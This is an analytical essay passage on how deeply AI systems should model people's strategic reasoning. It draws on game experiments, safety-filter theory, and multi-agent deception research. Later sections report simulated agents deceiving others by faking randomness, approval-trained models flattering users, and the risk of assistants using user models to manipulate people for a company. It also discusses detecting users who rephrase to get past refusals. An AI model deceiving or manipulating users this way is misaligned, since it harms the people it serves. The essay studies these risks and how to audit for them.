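Games test whether a model can reason about another player, but they are weak evidence of how deeply an assistant will reason in conversation. In a game, the model is told the rules and payoffs and only has to pick a number. In conversation, an assistant has to infer what someone wants and may not realise that the person is responding to what it did earlier. On the other hand, it can ask questions, and it is trying to help the person rather than beat them.

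Wording also affects the results. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's two-thirds game rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which moves it from level 2 to level 1. Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5. If a paraphrase can change a model's apparent depth by a full level, a score from one prompt can't predict how the model will behave across thousands of differently worded conversations.

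In Liu and colleagues' games, talking to an advisor lowered the estimated level of five of the six models. The researchers suggest that the conversation may have made the models more cooperative. If so, the lower levels may not mean that the models thought less about their opponents, but they do suggest a model can behave differently after a discussion.

None of these experiments tested whether an assistant can anticipate how a person will respond to a refusal, advice or a warning. Researchers could test this by showing a model real conversations that stop at a refusal and asking it to predict what the user did next, such as giving up, rephrasing the request, inventing a reason or explaining a real one. Comparing the predictions with what users did would show whether the model overestimates or underestimates how strategically people act. A second test would need to check whether the model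 uses its predictions when deciding how to reply.

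## How deep a model of people is deep enough

A language model that can follow ten steps of strategic reasoning will seldom need all ten. The number worth modelling depends mainly on how strongly a system and its users react to each other, and on whether the system can commit to a rule.

### How fast mutual adjustment settles

Suppose people adjust to a system and the system adjusts to them in repeated rounds. If each round leaves a fraction r of the distance to the point where both would settle, a gap of 20 units shrinks to 20r<sup>n</sup> after n rounds. Getting within 1 unit takes 2 rounds if r is 0.1, 5 rounds if r is 0.5 and 29 rounds if r is 0.9. These figures follow from the definition of r and are not measurements of any real system.

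A designer who predicts the settling point by following each reaction in turn has to simulate the same number of rounds. When feedback is weak, one step is nearly enough. It removes 18 of the 20 units at r = 0.1, but only 2 at r = 0.9. In the guessing game, each step multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so a player who starts from 50 needs ten steps to get within 1 of the equilibrium.

Strong feedback therefore seems to require a very deep model, but only if people actually reach the settling point. Most first-time players of the guessing game stopped after a step or two, and anyone who had worked out all ten steps would have lost. Experienced users may eventually reach the settling point by reacting to what happened last time. A designer can then observe where they end up instead of deducing it, though the outcome may be a bad one.

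### Committing to a rule

A designer who can commit to a rule doesn't have to follow the chain of reactions at all. Let θ be the rule, z(θ) the behaviour it leads to, and L(θ, z) the loss. The designer looks for the rule with the lowest L(θ, z(θ)), which usually lies where a small change in θ no longer makes any difference:

∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂z) · z′(θ) = 0

The first term represents learning and the second represents steering. Repeated retraining leaves out steering. For the warehouse robot, the full equation gives the best margin, 16 cm, in one calculation.

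The designer needs an accurate model of only one response, z(θ), which is depth 1, because the equation doesn't include what people expect the system to expect. Some people may have reached that response through four steps of reasoning and others by habit, but a curve measured in trials already reflects both. The strength of the feedback doesn't matter either, because the designer isn't waiting for repeated adjustments to converge.

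The curve has to describe people who have had time to learn the rule, and the designer has to keep to the rule afterwards, as with the tutor's slow help.

Systems that adapt to each user are harder to analyse. If an assistant becomes more lenient with people who seem trustworthy, some will behave well to earn the leniency, and the designer has to allow for that at depth 2. The designer can instead treat the whole updating procedure as the rule and measure how people respond to it. This leaves only one response to model, but the trials must be long enough for people to discover how the procedure works.

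### When only some people are strategic

Now suppose a designer has to choose one rule for a mixed population, and that the strategic people want something the designer wants to prevent. These invented scores are the designer's:

| | Naive person | Strategic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth-0 rule** | 10 | 0 |
| **Depth-1 rule** | 7 | 6 |

If a share s of people are strategic, the depth-0 rule averages 10(1 − s) and the depth-1 rule averages 7(1 − s) + 6s, or 7 − s. The depth-1 rule is better when s is above one-third. In general, the threshold is a/(a + b), where a is how much worse the deeper rule does with naive people (3 here) and b is how much better it does with strategic ones (6 here).

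The threshold may be much lower for a safety rule. If a strategic person who gets past the depth-0 rule causes enough harm to make the payoff −50 instead of 0, then b is 56 and the deeper rule is better once about 5% of people are strategic. The deeper rule also has the better worst case here, whereas the literal robot did when the person and the robot shared a payoff.

A designer who could tell the two kinds of people apart would use the depth-0 rule with one kind and the depth-1 rule with the other, and would average 10 − 4s. At the one-third threshold, that average is 8.7, compared with 6.7 for either rule alone. The gain from telling people apart is largest at this threshold and very small when nearly everyone is of one kind.

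### Diminishing returns to depth

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had computer agents play competitive games against each other to find out how much still deeper models help (*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, 2013). The agents differed in their "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want. A zero-order agent predicts its opponent's next move from past moves. A first-order agent considers that its opponent may be predicting its moves in the same way, a second-order agent considers that its opponent may be first-order, and so on. These orders correspond roughly to depths of modelling.

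Three of the four games were versions of rock–paper–scissors: the ordinary game, one with five options that each lose to one other, and one with five options that each lose to two others. Agents played 20 games in a row against the same opponent. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, using each token only once. The higher token wins the round.

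First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them in most conditions. Third-order agents beat second-order ones only narrowly. In Limited Bidding, where scores ran from −1 to 1, their average score exceeded 0.1 only against opponents that never learned. Fourth-order agents had no advantage over third-order ones in three of the games and very little in the other. When these two played any of the three versions of rock–paper–scissors, the faster learner usually won.

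The pattern was the same with five options, so it can't be explained by a three-move game leaving room for only three different predictions. De Weerd and colleagues trace it to how a second-order agent responds to a third-order one. None of the second-order agent's predictions work, so it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a zero-order agent. When the third-order agent exploits this, the second-order predictions start to work again and the second-order agent regains confidence in them. It keeps changing its strategy this way, so the third-order agent never has a stable strategy to exploit.

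A deeper model of people matters more when past behaviour is a poor guide. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022), two negotiators compete to trade coloured chips with a third player, who can accept only one offer. Everyone needs particular colours to cross a board to a goal. When the board and goals stayed the same for 1,001 games, a zero-order negotiator facing a zero-order rival gained about 15 points by trading, and a first-order one gained 16.8. When every game had a new board and new goals, the zero-order negotiator gained nothing and the first-order one gained 22. There are 5<sup>25</sup> possible boards, so the zero-order negotiator had no relevant past to learn from and asked for every chip while offering none.

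In this game, third-order reasoning still gave negotiators a small advantage over rivals who used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning did not. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), an earlier study of similar negotiations, found diminishing returns above the second order.

*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) found that when negotiators did not know each other's goals, first-order reasoning helped agents little, but second-order reasoning helped them greatly because it let them work out how to communicate what they wanted. People who negotiated with these agents also spontaneously used second-order reasoning when the agent could. A system that models people more deeply may therefore lead them to think further ahead too.

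Simulated agents always choose the option they believe is best, which makes them easier to predict than people. In the game where each option lost to two others, agents were often indifferent between two replies, and theory of mind helped less. People respond noisily, like the loan applicants who misjudged the threshold, so deeper models of them probably stop helping sooner.

Too deep a model can also do harm. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), reports that agents with deep models of others were better at detecting bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour, much as the pedagogic robot did.

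### Planning for the worst case

A designer who can't tell how people will reason may choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. In the table of scores, that is the depth-1 rule, whose worst score is 6, compared with 0 for the simple rule. Choosing this way requires a list of what people might do, but not how likely each action is. However, it can lower the average score. If 1 person in 100 is strategic, the depth-1 rule averages 6.99 and the simple rule 9.9. Planning for the worst case can also leave a robot barely able to move. For example, a car that plans for any pedestrian to leap out at any moment has to crawl past every pavement.

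Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to plan for the worst without freezing. They treat a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, as limits that the AI must never cross. The value of a situation z is then

V(z) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>h</sub> min<sub>t</sub> ℓ(z<sub>t</sub>)

π is the AI's policy, h is any human behaviour within an allowed set, and ℓ is a safety margin that falls below zero when the AI judges that someone's critical need has gone unmet. V is the lowest value ℓ ever reaches if the AI does its best and the person does the worst the set allows. If V is zero or more, the AI can keep the person safe from that point on.

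The AI does its ordinary task while a "safety filter" checks each action in advance. The filter steps in only if an action would lead to a situation from which the cautious policy could no longer guarantee safety. In the paper's example, a child home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave sounds harmless, but the child might pick a metal one, so the filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

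Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filtered AI that starts in a safe situation stays safe, provided that the filter's forecasts are accurate and people's actions stay within the set the filter allows for. This holds however many steps ahead people reason, so the difficulty is in choosing the set. If it is too wide, the AI becomes overcautious, and if it is too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds when someone does something unexpected. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate a range of plausible human responses.

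They also suggest that designers could exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful. That may be reasonable for microwaves, but in crisis support it would exclude the people the system is for. If the set instead includes a person who says nothing and then comes to harm, no action by the chatbot can guarantee safety. V is then negative whatever the chatbot does, so the method gives no reason to prefer a gentle escalation rule to a harsh one, a choice that requires probabilities.

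When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems, whose motion follows well-understood laws. Their evidence about chatbots was anecdotal, such as GPT-4's ability to recognise that a metal bowl in a microwave is dangerous. A chatbot filter also has to predict what a person will do several messages later. A convincing test would record what real users do after getting filtered advice and count how often they step outside the allowed set.

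### Trusting the model only partly

The restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson and colleagues proposed in 2007 for poker programs, is a compromise between trusting a model of people and planning for the worst. It assumes the model is right with probability p. Otherwise, the opponent knows the player's strategy and chooses the best reply to it. The player picks the strategy with the best average result over both possibilities.

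Rock–paper–scissors shows how this works. Suppose the model predicts that the opponent always plays rock, and a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

| Trust in the model (p) | Best strategy | Average if the model is right | Average against the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each option equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Paper 2/3 of the time, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

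The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the possible loss. A designer could divide checks the same way between a type of fraud that is common in past records and types that fraudsters might switch to.

The method needs a value for p, which the model can't supply. A designer could estimate it from how often earlier models failed after release. The method also assumes that anyone who departs from the model is an opponent. That is fair for fraudsters, but people who use a crisis line in an unexpected way are more likely to be confused or frightened than hostile.

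### Keeping a probability for each kind of person

A system that meets the same person repeatedly can learn how deeply that person reasons. It starts with a probability for each level of reasoning and updates them after each of the person's actions. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are trying to get round its refusals. They rephrase a refused request 60% of the time, while other users do so 20% of the time. One rephrased request raises the probability that a user is strategic from 10% to 25%, and a second raises it to 50%. With the scores in the earlier table, the chatbot should switch to the depth-1 rule after the second.

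The agents in the rock–paper–scissors games similarly kept a confidence between 0 and 1 in each order of reasoning they could use, and raised or lowered it according to how well that order predicted the opponent. With a learning speed of 0.6, one correct prediction raised a confidence of 0.9 to 0.96. Confidence in a higher order did not rise if a lower order had made the same correct prediction, which kept agents from assuming more depth than they needed.

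Updating requires a list of the kinds of people the system may meet and a good forecast of how each behaves. It works badly if people change levels from one situation to the next, as many did in the experiments. It can also be fooled. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) simulated a 12-round game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money each round. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything that round.

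The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep as much as possible. Rejecting a selfish sender's low offer leads that sender to raise the next one. Rejecting a random sender's offers achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept them all. A sender who reasons one step further exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply. The low offers don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other.

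### Noticing that nobody on the list fits

The receiver can't work out what the deeper sender is planning, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add two checks to the updating. (Their method's name joins the Hebrew letter aleph to the abbreviation for a standard framework in which agents model one another.)

For each kind of sender on the list, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Random offers are hard to compress, while one low offer repeated many times compresses well. If the actual offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, that kind of sender fails the check. In the other check, the receiver compares its total earnings with what it would expect from each kind of sender. It permanently rules out any kind that fails either check.

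Once the receiver has ruled out everyone on the list, it abandons its model for a fixed policy. In games of pure conflict it plans for the worst case, and in the offer game it rejects every further offer, which hurts both players. The threat works because the deeper sender can foresee it. At one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The sender still pretended to be random, but to be convincing it had to make more varied offers and a fairer total. The best settings doubled the receiver's usual takings of about 0.1 per round when the sender was willing to keep as little as a tenth of the money. If the sender insisted on keeping half, most settings led to an early breakdown that left both with less.

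False alarms are the main weakness. With strict settings, the receiver almost always ended up rejecting a sender whose offers really were random. Even with loose settings, it earned about 0.4 per round from such a sender, instead of the 0.5 it would have earned by accepting every offer. This happens partly because the checks run in every round and a single failure is permanent. An unexpectedly generous sender can also set off the alarm.

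In the simulation, the only senders missing from the list of expected types were deceivers. In real use, they may also be people the designers never thought about, such as a user who is in shock or writing in a second language, and refusing to deal with such a person again would be a terrible response. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the behaviour fits. When the fit is poor, an assistant could then ask a question or pass the case to a human. These responses would do less to deter a real deceiver, so a designer has to decide whether that is worse than shutting out an honest user.

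### Using the model to manipulate people

A system that can predict how people will respond to each of its possible actions can also choose the one that gets the response its owner wants. It doesn't need a deep model of people to do this. In the offer game, the sender deceived the receiver by reasoning just one step further, and the deception relied on the receiver's careful updating.

Bajcsy and Fisac accept that someone could misuse their methods in this way. They note that language models trained to win users' approval already tend to flatter them, and that systems able to plan further ahead could serve a third party at the user's expense. But they argue that a safety filter is harder to misuse than other models of people because it considers everything a person might plausibly do, without estimating which response is most likely. They also want the filter to be secured against tampering,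 with regulatory oversight.

Their argument is only partly convincing. A list of possible responses is less useful to a manipulator than a forecast of the most likely one. But to avoid being overcautious, a filter needs a narrow set of possible responses, and producing one takes a good simulator of people. Nothing stops a company from using the same simulator to find the most persuasive message.

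Modelling people deeply can sometimes help them. In the 2022 negotiations, the third player gained 21.4 points on average when both negotiators were zero-order and 28.1 when both were second-order, while the negotiators' own gains fell from about 15 to 14.4. The second-order negotiators' generosity was strategic. De Weerd and colleagues found that they made more generous offers only when they believed their rival might do the same. The third player benefited because it could see both offers and reject either one. Someone who relies on a single assistant, and can't see what it left out, has much less protection.

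The reasons for committing to a rule are therefore also reasons not to give a deployed system a detailed model of each user. A designer can measure how a population responds to several possible rules, then choose one and publish it, and the system that applies it doesn't need to predict how any individual will behave. This gives up some of the benefits of personal treatment, and the designer can still choose a rule that serves the company. But outsiders can examine a published rule more easily than a prediction made during a private conversation.

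Where an assistant needs to model individuals, auditors can look for signs of deception. Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions: it benefits the deceiver, it creates a false belief, the belief leads the victim to act against their own interests, and the victim can't detect it. They estimate the damage by comparing what the victim received with what the victim expected. Similarly, an auditor of an assistant that gives financial advice could ask users what they expect from each recommendation and later check what they got. If users keep ending up worse off than they expected while the company earns more, the assistant may be using its model of them against them.
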